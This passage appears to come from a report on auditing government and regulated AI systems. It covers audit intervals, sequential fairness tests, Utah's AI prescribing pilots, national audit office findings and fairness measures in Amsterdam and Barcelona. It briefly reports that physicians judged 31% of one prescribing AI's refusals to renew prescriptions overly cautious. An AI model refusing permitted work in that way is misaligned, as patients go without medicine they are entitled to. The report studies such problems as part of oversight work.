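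If an auditor runs n random tests for a serious failure and finds none, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. So 300 clean tests support a claim that the rate is under 1%, and 3,000 support a claim that it is under 0.1%. An auditor who examines 30 files and finds nothing wrong can rule out only failure rates above roughly 10%.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates how many audits it takes to catch at least one failure. If a quarter of the audited items would fail, 17 audits give a 99% chance of catching one. If only 2% would fail, the same chance requires 228 audits. The paper recommends relying more on signs of risk when failures are rare. That helps find faults, but the auditor should still pick some cases at random, because a sample of suspicious cases can't show how common the fault is.

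A large sample does not correct for errors by the reviewers who decide the cases afresh. If they notice only half of the model's mistakes in each group, true error rates of 2% and 4% will look like 1% and 2%, and the auditor will need about 2,300 cases per group to detect the smaller gap. It is worse if reviewers notice all the mistakes in one group and half in the other, because equal error rates will then look unequal. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring how much time AI saves, describes the same two effects. Before trusting a comparison, an auditor could plant known errors in each group's files and see whether reviewers find them equally often.

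### Watching continuously without false alarms

An office could test the model continuously instead of choosing an interval, but ordinary statistical tests are designed for a single look at a sample size fixed in advance. If an office tests each month's new cases at the 5% level, a perfectly fair model has a 46% chance of setting off at least one alarm in a year, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

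Sequential tests solve this problem. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which an imaginary gambler suspects that a model is unfair. She starts with £1 and, before each new pair of cases, one from each group, bets part of her money on which group will get the higher output.

For the fraud model, suppose the auditor starts with £1 and bets a fifth of her money on the model flagging the older of two claimants. If the model flags only the older claimant, her money grows by a fifth. If it flags only the younger one, she loses a fifth. If it flags both or neither, nothing changes. When the model flags both groups at the same rate, her gains and losses cancel out on average, whatever her betting strategy. Ville's inequality then limits her chance of ever reaching £20 to at most 5%. If she raises the alarm only at £20, that is also the maximum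 chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the test, even if she checks the result every day.

If the model is unfair, her money tends to grow. With flag rates of 6% and 4%, as in the imagined ministry, she would typically reach £20 after roughly 1,400 pairs. The ministry scores that many older claims in less than a month. In practice she would need longer, because she doesn't know the best stake at the start and has to adjust it based on earlier results. The ministry would probably still hear about the problem months before a yearly audit.

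Chugg and colleagues tried the method on data about credit defaults, insurance and the US census. The method can handle a model that changes during the test. It can also use data that an agency collected for another purpose, if the auditor knows how likely each case was to be included. The auditor can set a tolerance so that a trivial difference does not eventually trigger an alarm.

The test cannot show whether a difference is justified. The ministry's criterion allowed more flags where there was more fraud, and investigators may take months to confirm fraud. The test also covers only the groups and outcomes someone chose to track. An alarm is a good reason to start an audit, but audits are still needed when months pass without one.

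### Events that should trigger an audit

The interval formula assumes that faults arise at a steady rate. In fact they tend to cluster around changes, so some events should prompt an audit whatever the date:

- The vendor updates or replaces the model, or somebody changes its instructions, filters or thresholds.
- The public body uses the system for a new purpose or on a new group of people.
- The law or policy behind the decisions changes.
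- The system gains authority, for example because officials stop reviewing some of its outputs.
- A monitored figure leaves its normal range, or a sequential test raises an alarm.
- The system causes a serious incident, or appeals against its decisions start to succeed unusually often.
- Another public body finds a fault in the same product.

An audit prompted by an event, such as a model update, can be limited to whatever the event might have affected. Gomez and colleagues suggest that findings about a model go out of date quickly, while findings about an organisation's governance last much longer. After a model update, the auditor should rerun the tests of the model's outputs but may not need to ask again who is accountable for the model.

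An auditor can't tell whether a figure has left its normal range unless somebody recorded what normal was. *Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) proposes that British departments record this in a system's first weeks of live use. Its example is a tool that sends incoming letters to the right official. At launch, the department would record what kinds of letters arrive, how accurately and quickly the tool routes them, and whether it treats demographic groups alike, then set alert thresholds. The alerts could then show if, for example, a policy change brought in many letters of a previously rare kind and the tool started to misroute them. Chakraborty has not yet tested the proposal in a department, but the recording would take little effort and can't be done later.

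Scheduled audits are needed alongside triggered ones, because some faults have no visible cause and some model changes may go unannounced. *Optimal adaptive inspection and maintenance planning for deteriorating structural systems* (2021) cites engineering studies of single components in which two fairly simple rules, inspecting at regular intervals and inspecting whenever the estimated risk of failure crossed a threshold, each cost about as much as the mathematically optimal plan. Auditing on a fixed date and in response to a list of triggers combines the two rules.

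### Objections to the calculation

Some people will object that a ministry should not weigh a claimant's rights against the cost of an audit. If the law forbids discrimination, the ministry can't excuse it by saying it was too expensive to detect. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) notes that the engineering models optimise only for economic cost, which is more appropriate for railway tracks than for decisions that affect people.

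One way to meet this objection is to limit the risk of an undetected fault instead of putting a price on harm. Nakagawa (1980) did this for standby generators, scheduling checks often enough to keep the probability of an unnoticed failure below a chosen bound. Suppose a legislature wants no more than a 5% chance that a fault is present when the auditor arrives. If faults occur on average once every five years, audits must be about three months apart, whatever they cost. The US Federal Railroad Administration has developed similar procedures for a whole population of units, so that at a stated level of confidence no more than a certain percentage are faulty. An audit office could apply the same idea to all of a government's high-risk systems.

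The limit avoids putting a price on a claimant's distress, but the legislature still has to decide how much risk is tolerable. A 1% limit would require an audit about every two and a half weeks, and no schedule brings the risk to zero. A sensible arrangement would be to set a legal minimum frequency for systems that affect rights, and to use the cost formula only to justify auditing more often.

For most new systems, nobody knows λ. Even after five years without a fault, the true rate could be as high as 0.6 a year, by the same rule of three. But the total cost grows much more slowly than the error in the auditor's estimate of λ. An estimate that is wrong by a factor of four makes the interval wrong by a factor of two and raises the total cost to 25% above the minimum. An error of a factor of a hundred raises it to about five times the minimum. An auditor therefore needs only a rough estimate,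 but should lean towards frequent audits at first and lengthen the interval as evidence comes in.

The most serious problem is that the formula treats each system separately, even though many offices may use the same model. A hundred offices with the £500,000 system would each pay for a yearly audit, for a total of £5 million a year. A fault in the shared model would harm all of them at once, and officials handling appeals would have to deal with all the errors together. Auditing the shared model centrally every five weeks, for £500,000 a year, would be far better. The offices would then check only what differs between them, such as staffing and local settings.

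Sharing findings would help even without a central auditor. If the hundred offices spread their yearly audits evenly, one of them would audit the model every three or four days. If they shared their findings, they would all learn of a common fault within days, instead of taking about six months on average to find it themselves.

### Routine audits and complaints

A government could also wait for people to complain. In 1984 the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz compared two ways for the US Congress to oversee agencies. In "police patrols", Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire alarms", it sets up rules that let citizens and interest groups complain, and acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer fire alarms. With patrols, Congress spends time on conduct that bothers nobody and may still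 miss the violations that do harm. Complaints direct its attention to problems that people care about, and the complainants put in much of the time and money.

*Inspection Procedures when Failure Symptoms Are Delayed* studies a system that fails silently and shows symptoms only later, so that either an inspection or the symptoms can reveal the failure. In a government AI system, complaints are the symptoms of a fault. In the simplest case, where complaints always reveal a fault after the same delay, routine audits are worth their cost only if that delay is longer than the best interval between audits.

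For the £500,000 system, that interval is one year. If complaints reliably exposed each fault within nine months, relying on them alone would cost £75,000 a year in harm, and adding a yearly audit would raise the total to about £97,000. Complaints alone are probably enough for a fault such as a ministry's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours.

Complaints won't reliably reveal that a fraud model flags older people too often, because claimants can't see how the model treated others. Nor will they reliably reveal errors in people's favour, because somebody who wrongly receives a benefit has little reason to report it. Complaints also come mostly from people with the time and confidence to make them, so a fault that harms recent immigrants may produce fewer complaints than a smaller one that harms retired civil servants. Faults like these take a very long time to come to light through complaints,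 so the calculation favours routine audits.

Audits and complaints can also improve each other. Auditors can use complaints to decide where to look, and they can check whether complaints arrive at all. If an office receives none about a system that affects thousands of people, the auditor might test whether claimants know the system exists.

### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah let an AI from Nolla Health issue initial prescriptions for acne treatment (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review). Utah regulates the system rather than using it, but the state still had to decide how closely someone should check a system with real authority, and when to relax those checks.

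ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. In the third, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

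The state has kept some useful powers. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) sets a 12-month pilot, bars the company from disclaiming liability for harm from the AI's outputs, and requires a signed amendment for any change to the agreed plan. Auditors vetted by the state can receive patient data with identities removed. But the routine evidence comes from the company, which sends the state monthly reports on measures such as patient numbers and observed outcomes, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*.

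Review can reasonably loosen as a record builds, because a good record lowers the plausible rate of faults. By the rule of three, a record of 100 patients without a serious adverse event is compatible with a true rate of up to 3%, and a record of 600 with a rate of up to 0.5%. If reviewing every case was right at the start, the square-root rule would support cutting review to about 40% of cases (1/√6) after this sixfold fall in the upper limit. Cutting it to 10% would need a hundredfold fall in expected harm.

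Reviewing 10% of prescriptions may still be enough for acne creams. The company calls the condition well understood and low risk, and full review may always have been more than the risk required. But a 10% sample will reveal ordinary mistakes slowly. If the AI wrote 200 prescriptions a month and 1% were wrong, a physician reading 20 of them would have an 18% chance each month of seeing a wrong one, and would take five or six months on average to find the first. The review of every side effect should catch some mistakes sooner, but not a prescription that doesn't work.

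An earlier Utah pilot is a harder case. Doctronic's AI renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs, including psychiatric medication. Physicians were to review the first 250 cases before the AI began renewing prescriptions without direct oversight. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* reports researchers' concern about drugs that need frequent dose changes and patients whose condition can change quickly. For these patients, 250 error-free cases would be weak evidence of safety, because the dangerous situations may be too rare to appear among them.

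Early results also gave reason for caution. Before the pilot, company data showed over 99% agreement between the AI and doctors, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months of the pilot, physicians agreed with 91% of the AI's recommendations to renew. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but a regulator who relied on the first would have expected far fewer disagreements.

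The agreement rate also depends on how one defines agreement. When the first physician wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found the renewal appropriate. A pilot with Nolla's 95% threshold would fail if only the first physician's judgment counted, but would pass if approval from either physician were enough. The state should therefore define agreement before the results come in, as an auditor does with any other criterion.

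After seven months, Utah still had the Doctronic pilot in its first phase and had begun an independent review, rather than loosening review on schedule regardless of the evidence. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reported no serious safety incidents but called for more time before drawing firm conclusions. The state's medical licensing board, which learned of the pilot only after launch, asked for an immediate suspension in April.

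A system's good record is also not enough to justify lighter review after the system is changed. Physicians judged 31% of the AI's refusals to renew prescriptions overly cautious, and Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. That may well help patients who need their medicine, but the adjusted system would be approving the kind of case that the old one refused. Physicians should therefore go back to reviewing those cases in full before the state relaxes oversight any further.

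## What national audit offices have found in files and interviews

Utah could require physicians' reviews because Nolla needed the state's permission to prescribe. A ministry that runs its own fraud model usually has no such regulator above it, so the national audit office is the outside body most likely to examine the model.

### How an audit office examines an algorithm

Audit offices work for the legislature. Britain's National Audit Office scrutinises public spending for Parliament, and its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons. The office is independent of the government and the civil service, and ministers can dispute its conclusions but cannot change them. Its *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) explains that it audits departments' accounts and reports on whether they have spent public money well.

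An audit of an algorithm works much like an audit of accounts. The office chooses a system, preferably one where a fault would do a lot of harm. Its auditors ask for documents, such as the supplier's contract, the test results and the list of staff with access. They interview the officials who run the system and compare the answers with the files. They may also test a control, for example by checking whether former staff can still log in. The office then sends its findings to the minister and publishes the report with the minister's reply. It can recommend changes but can't order them, so it relies on parliament to press for them.

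The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a guide to auditing AI systems in 2021. *GAO Publishes Groundbreaking Framework for AI Accountability*, an article in the INTOSAI Journal, which is published by the international association of audit offices, describes the guide's four parts: governance, data, performance and monitoring. Each part lists questions to ask, procedures to follow and types of evidence to collect, so that auditors who are not AI specialists can use it. The guide covers a system's whole life. For example, auditors check whether an agency has moved a tool from one use to another and whether the tool's performance has drifted since launch.

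### The Dutch framework

The Netherlands Court of Audit developed a framework of its own, because the Dutch government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Understanding algorithms*, published in January 2021, sets out five aspects for auditors to assess:

- governance and accountability, such as who is responsible for the algorithm and what the organisation has agreed with suppliers
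- the model and its data, including tests of the output and checks for bias
- privacy
- general IT controls, such as access rights and back-ups
- ethics, which runs through the other four and covers human checks, safety, fairness and whether anybody can explain how the algorithm works.

The Court tried the framework on three algorithms. One recommended extra checks on citizens' applications, another flagged unusual objects for inspectors, and the third used facial recognition to let people into a building. None was a black box, and the Court found no fully self-learning algorithms in central government. This made the algorithms easier to audit than a modern language model, because nobody wrote down the rules a language model follows.

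The Court concluded more broadly that ministries recognised the importance of privacy but took little account of ethics, and that they built algorithms around the government's interests instead of citizens'. It also found that ministries risked becoming dependent on suppliers that owned the software.

### Three passes and six failures

In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit applied the framework to nine algorithms, each at a different organisation. The Court looked for algorithms in current use that had a large impact on citizens or businesses and a high risk of irresponsible use, and it wanted a spread of types and policy areas. Three of the nine met all the basic requirements.

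| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result | Main faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive | Pass | |
| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to number plates | Pass | |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks that benefit payments are in order | Pass | |
| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Fail | No independent check that it works; no assessment of data protection; unclear responsibilities |
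| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | Fail | Unclear responsibilities after outsourcing |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | Fail | No check for bias |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Assesses businesses' claims for Covid support | Fail | Weak IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Assesses claims for housing benefit | Fail | Weak IT controls |
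| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses claims for state pensions | Fail | Weak IT controls |

The most common fault, found in six of the nine organisations, was not knowing which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. This matters for values as well as security, because someone could change an income limit or corrupt a claimant's record without anyone being able to trace the change.

The passport photograph system had more serious problems. The identity office had outsourced the system's development and management without agreeing who was responsible for what, and it could not verify for itself that the algorithm judged photographs correctly. If the algorithm wrongly rejected more pictures of people with dark skin, the office might never notice. The Court warned that this could lead to discrimination but did not find that it had, which would take a statistical analysis of outcomes.

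The driver-testing office's system passed although it had more power over people. It makes some decisions automatically, and somebody could lose their licence because of a wrong one. The result depended on how well the organisation controlled its system, not on the stakes. But drivers can't tell from a pass against basic requirements how often the system wrongly finds a healthy person unfit.

A failed audit can be just as hard to interpret. The housing benefit algorithm pays out automatically when an application meets all the conditions, and sends unclear cases to an official, which takes longer. It failed because of its IT controls, and may still have paid tenants the right amount all along.

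### What happened after the audit

The State Secretary for Digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings and to inform parliament of further measures before the summer. The Netherlands Court of Audit published her reply (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2022), which listed the verdict on each algorithm and rated the risks as low for three and medium to high for six. The police and the migration service were less willing to act. The Court called their responses particularly worrying and asked the responsible minister to make them address the risks. MPs also asked how often the police had used the forecasting system in 2021 and for what, according to a record of the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament.

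These promises and questions did not themselves fix the faults, and only a second examination of the same six systems could confirm that the faults were gone. Switching a system off is not always a fix either. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

The Court now regularly audits algorithms. In a February 2025 letter (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025), the state secretary told parliament that the Court was examining three of them in its yearly accountability audit, as it had in previous years. The state secretary added that the Court could not yet name them but that the organisations concerned already knew. The Algemene Rekenkamer's audit of the justice ministry's 2025 annual report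 has a section on another police algorithm, iTrechter, which was not among the original nine.

In the Court's 2024 survey, Dutch organisations rated 30 of their AI systems as high-risk and had 120 in use. At three systems a year, the Court would need ten years to audit every high-risk system and 40 years to audit every system in use, even if it never repeated an audit and ignored simpler algorithms. Under the interval formula, a system whose faults do £500,000 of harm a year would be audited every year.

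A slow pace of auditing could still deter neglect, because an organisation doesn't know far in advance whether the Court will choose it. If the Court drew three of the 70 surveyed organisations at random each year, each would have about a 4% chance of being audited. The villages in Olken's Indonesian study normally had about the same chance, and evidently a lot of misconduct still occurred there.

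### The survey of 433 systems

For *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 organisations to list the AI systems they used, were trying out or had abandoned in the past five years. All of them replied. The report counts 433 systems, of which 167 were still experiments and 141 had ended. Most organisations had no more than three in use, but the police had 23.

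Organisations could not tell whether 35% of the AI systems they had in use were meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set a goal beforehand. The full Dutch report, the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), adds that 54% of all the systems had no demonstrable risk assessment. Organisations said that 28% had none, and they did not know whether another 26% had one. Early experiments probably account for some of these, but a third of the high-risk systems also had no assessment. A few organisations were not sure whether they were using a system that the EU's AI Act would prohibit.

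Only 22 of the 433 systems appeared in the government's public register of algorithms, though not every system had to be registered. The Court also noted that organisations have an incentive to rate their systems as low-risk, because they then avoid the Act's strict requirements. American agencies have the same incentive to decide that a system is not high-impact.

The organisations reported all these figures themselves, and the Court did not check whether they were correct or complete. Organisations that had lost track of their systems presumably left some out, so the true total may be higher. The Court carried out in-depth interviews at only 11 organisations. It deliberately made no judgements or recommendations, so the survey was not an audit in the sense used here.

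The survey was still useful because it let parliament ask about systems it had not known about. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2024), dated about three weeks after the survey came out, contains the state secretary's answers to a committee's questions. The exchange continued in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Ergin and Szabó, 2025), where Ergin, an MP, asked State Secretary Szabó what he thought of the missing risk analyses.

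### Twelve audit offices compare notes

Between May 2024 and December 2025, audit offices from 12 countries carried out a joint study under the European Organisation of Supreme Audit Institutions (EUROSAI). Israel's office led the study, and the other countries included Albania, Estonia, France and Switzerland. The offices chose nine topics by vote, including regulation, security, staffing and government projects. They wrote more than 92 questions on these topics, though some offices could not get answers to all of them.

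EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) covers countries' readiness for AI and does not judge particular systems. Its finding on ethics is the most relevant to value alignment. Every country had a body responsible for overseeing AI, but only about half had published guidelines, and ethics often remained "a principles-level commitment without consistent, testable assurance". A government may have promised fairness, for example, without deciding what evidence would show that a system was unfair. An auditor then has to write the criterion or report that there isn't one.

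Many countries reported productivity gains, but they concentrated on measuring efficiency and paid less attention to service quality, model performance, or risk. Monitoring was also inconsistent. A ministry that measured its fraud model only by claims processed per hour would not be counting needless checks, so it could honestly report success even as those checks increased.

Every country relied on outside companies for computing infrastructure and was short of AI experts. Each problem makes the other worse, because a ministry without experts cannot easily question what a supplier tells it. EUROSAI recommends clearer accountability, better records of how systems reach their results and, where appropriate, checks before launch. These recommendations are sensible, but an auditor can test a principle only when somebody attaches a measure to it, as the imagined ministry's auditor did.

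Audit offices' powers also differ. In some of the 12 countries, including Latvia and Slovakia, the national office's mandate can cover local authorities as well as central government, while Italy divides the work among central and regional chambers. One national office may therefore be able to audit a city's benefit software when another cannot. Publication of several of the national reports behind the study was also unconfirmed, which limits what citizens can learn from it.

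### The American tax service

Several recent audits have examined AI at the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), most of them by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). TIGTA is part of the Treasury, so unlike GAO, it is not independent of the executive, but it is separate from the IRS and works much like an audit office.

TIGTA's *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Practices*, which Targeted News Service dates to 24 September 2026, examined the IRS under the White House's rules for high-impact AI. IRS managers and data scientists said in interviews that they had checked the quality of the data behind their AI systems, but the files contained much less evidence of this. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) quotes the central finding that one of five cases had documents describing the testing procedures,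 and the other four "did not have any testing documentation".

TIGTA accepted that the checks had taken place, so the fault was in the records. Poor records are less serious than not testing, but they still matter because if the person who ran the tests leaves, nobody can repeat them after the model changes, and an outsider has only the agency's word that the model passed. Five cases are also very few. If TIGTA had drawn them at random from a large number of systems, the true share without documents could be anywhere from about 28% to 99%.

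IRS officials admitted that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk, but they had not made this a priority. Yet the IRS policy on AI governance calls for independent reviews of all high-impact uses and lets a senior official overrule a claim that a system is not high-impact. The IRS agreed to TIGTA's recommendation on data checks and said it had already acted on it. It also promised to complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact systems by November 2026, seven months after the White House deadline for such safeguards.

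GAO had looked at the same agency six months earlier. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 126 active uses of AI at the IRS in June 2025, of which 65 were either too sensitive to report publicly or exempt as research. A journalist working from the public inventory would have missed more than half of the uses, which shows how useful a right of access is. The internal list was also incomplete. GAO found that staff cuts had left the IRS without enough skilled people to support its AI tools. *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved* (Cohn, 2026) reports that the IRS had hundreds of uses by September 2026 and had not yet assessed the risks of some.

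TIGTA has also come closer to examining how AI affects taxpayers. In 2025 it reviewed the models that help the IRS choose which tax returns to investigate. Under the existing models, a high percentage of investigations ended with no change to the tax owed, so the IRS wasted time and burdened people who had paid correctly. The IRS had trained its new AI models on current returns instead of the results of past investigations. TIGTA (2025) argued that the IRS should still use those results to monitor and improve the models.

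This is good advice because the share of investigations that find nothing directly measures needless trouble for taxpayers. As with the fraud model, the IRS would also need a random sample of the returns it did not select.

Another TIGTA audit could not get that far because the IRS's data on the chatbots that answer taxpayers' questions was so unreliable that the agency could hardly tell whether they worked, according to Bramwell (2026), in *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*. An auditor can report that performance data is unreliable without knowing whether any taxpayer got a wrong answer.

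### Questions for a department's own committee

In May 2026 the British National Audit Office published a guide for the audit and risk committees that oversee management within public bodies, with questions they can ask managers before and during a project. Some questions cover basics, such as whether the data is good enough and who is accountable when AI comes inside a supplier's product. Others would help a committee to stop a bad project. For example, a committee should know in advance what evidence would lead managers to stop a pilot, because pilots can drift into live use without proper controls.

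The National Audit Office is also sceptical about promised savings. It points out that a few minutes saved on many separate tasks rarely add up to a useful block of time, and that faster steps don't speed up a process that still has to wait for approval. This gives committees a reason to ask for results instead of estimates.

The guide gives committees less help with values. One of its questions is whether a project has an achievable outcome that "aligns with ethical requirements", but a committee still has to decide which requirements those are. The guide also warns that suppliers, often large American technology companies, know far more than the officials who buy from them. Part-time committee members can't close that gap by asking good questions, which is an argument for a specialist evaluator of language models outside the executive.

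### What a good file can hide

The imagined ministry might do well if an audit office examined its fraud model through files and interviews. It could name a responsible official, produce a thorough contract and show that it controls access. Its investigators could sincerely say that they read every file. The model would still put a larger share of older claimants than of younger ones through needless checks.

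The Dutch framework could help auditors catch this because it includes a check for bias. But they could miss it if they only confirmed that the ministry had tested for bias, because the ministry could have chosen a comparison that the model passes and put that result in the file.

A well-documented system can also apply the wrong values. Colorado's benefits system would still have applied its unauthorised limits even with perfect access controls and a complete log of changes. An auditor would have had to compare the software's rules with the statute to see the problem.

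The file work is still useful. Without a record of who set a threshold, nobody can be held responsible for it, and without access to the supplier's software, a ministry can't fix the problems it finds. Files and interviews are also quick enough for an office with few specialists. But auditors should also request data on outcomes. For the fraud model, the numbers of claims scored, claims flagged and frauds confirmed in each age group would have been enough. An audit office has the power to demand these figures, which few outsiders have.

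An audit office could make the same request for many more systems than the few it examines in depth each year. The Netherlands Court of Audit could have asked for such a table for all 30 high-risk systems in its survey, then fully audited the three with the most worrying figures. Some organisations would reply that they don't hold the numbers, as DWP would for every protected characteristic except age. If the system decides who gets a benefit, that reply would be a reason to examine it more closely.

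## What outcome records show about deployed systems

An auditor can compare how different groups fared without examining the model itself, using counts of the claims it scored, the claims it flagged and the frauds that officials confirmed. The auditor links each recorded decision to what officials later found, then calculates the same rates for every group. Several rates are worth calculating, and a system that does well on one often does badly on another.

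### Three measures and why they conflict

The disparate impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by a reference group's. It does not measure whether the selections are correct. A low ratio is a concern when selection is a benefit, such as a place on a shortlist, and a high ratio is a concern when selection is a burden, such as a fraud investigation.

The false positive rate is the share of innocent people whom the system flags, and the auditor compares this rate between groups.

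A system is calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have done something wrong, whichever group they belong to. If the system only flags people, the share of flagged people who have done something wrong must be the same in each group, and so must the share of unflagged people who have.

Suppose a ministry has overpaid 300 of the 1,000 claimants in group A and 200 of the 1,000 in group B. It could choose between two models.

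| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overpaid claimants | 300 | 200 | 300 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 240 | 120 | 180 | 120 |
| Wrong flags | 160 | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Flag rate | 40% | 20% | 25% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 23% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 60% | 60% | 72% | 60% |

Model 1 is calibrated. In each group, 60% of the claimants it flags were overpaid, as were 10% of those it does not flag. But it flags group A at twice the rate of group B, and its false positive rate is more than twice as high for group A. Model 2 has equal false positive rates and catches 60% of the overpaid claimants in each group, but its flags are correct more often in group A, and its disparate impact ratio is still above 1, at 1.25.

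A flag cannot be calibrated and also have a ratio of 1 while the groups' base rates (the shares of claimants who really were overpaid) differ, and better engineering can't change that. A ratio of 1 means the model flags the same share of each group. Calibration means that the risk of overpayment among flagged claimants is the same in both groups, and so is the risk among unflagged claimants. If both conditions held, the groups' base rates would have to be equal.

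Calibration also conflicts with equal error rates. Let p be a group's base rate, t the share of overpaid claimants the model catches, and f the false positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is tp/(tp + f(1 − p)). If t and f are the same for both groups, this share is higher for the group with the higher base rate, unless the model makes no wrong flags.

The measures also protect different people. An honest claimant has most reason to care about the false positive rate. A manager with few investigators cares about the share of flags that are correct, because wrong flags waste the investigators' time. A community that investigators visit twice as often as its neighbours can reasonably object to the flag rate, even if most visits find something. No calculation can rank these interests, so choosing a measure is a value judgement. An auditor who leaves that choice to the ministry lets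 it choose the reference values.

### Amsterdam's choice of measure

Amsterdam's "Smart Check" model was meant to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. It used 15 characteristics, none of them explicitly gender or ethnic background. When the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports asked for code and documents in January 2023, the city handed them over at once. Data protection law kept the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests that the city ran, and they received only totals. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

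The first version of the model shows the conflict in real data. It flagged 53% of non-Dutch applicants and 35% of Dutch ones, a ratio of about 1.5. Its false positive rate was 44% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. But flags on Dutch applicants were wrong more often (40% against 33%), so by that measure the model was harder on them. These figures imply that officials considered about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones worth investigating.

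The city chose a fourth measure, the share of an entire group that the model wrongly flags, which was 17.7% for non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% for Dutch ones. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people, so the burden should fall evenly. It thought the share of flags that were wrong mattered mostly for efficiency. It then changed the weights of past cases in the training data. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western nationals but widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

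When base rates differ between groups, no model can be unbiased on every measure, but a bad model can improve on several at once. The imagined ministry's model flagged older claimants more often and less accurately, so retraining could help with both. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing bias on one measure must always increase it on another.

Before the live pilot, the City of Amsterdam claimed in a published description that the model was more even-handed than existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics, and better than staff at spotting applications worth investigating. The pilot, which ran from June to August 2023, supported neither claim. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and it now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others. Investigations increased, but the chance that an investigation found something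 barely changed. The city dropped the model in late November.

The most likely reason for the extra investigations is that the city set the threshold for a flag too low. More than half of the training cases had needed investigation, whereas staff normally flagged about 7% of the people on benefits. A low threshold doesn't explain why the bias changed direction, and nobody has established the cause. Tests on past applications had given the city good reason to expect a fairer model, and only records from live use showed otherwise.

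### Barcelona's employment agency

*Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) examines a series of decisions, whereas Amsterdam's auditors studied only one. It follows job seekers through the whole process at Barcelona Activa, the city's economic development agency, which matches them with employers. Galdón-Clavell works at the auditing firm Eticas. The audit was part of an EU research project, and the agency supplied about 497,000 records from September 2017 to September 2022. Each record pairs one candidate with one vacancy, so the same person can appear many times.

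An employer submits a vacancy, and the agency assigns it to an analyst. The analyst turns the requirements into filters and keywords and uses them to search TalentClue, a commercial recruitment platform. The analyst then picks a shortlist from the profiles the platform returns, and the employer interviews the candidates and decides whom to hire.

Overall, men and women were hired at about the same rate. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, and the difference was not statistically significant. Those shares imply a disparate impact ratio of about 0.93. American guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.80 as a warning sign of adverse impact, but Spanish and EU law set no such threshold.

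Splitting the shortlisting records by type of job gives a different picture.

| Type of job | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.010 |
| Salary €15,000–24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.786 |
| Salary over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.829 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.032 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.758 |

Women were at a disadvantage only for full-time and better-paid work. The vacancies that the process matched to women also paid €1,147 a year less on average. This pay gap persisted within 15 of 20 sectors and was statistically significant in 12 of them. The difference in shortlisting was largest at ages 46 to 55, where 10.4% of women and 13.3% of men were shortlisted.

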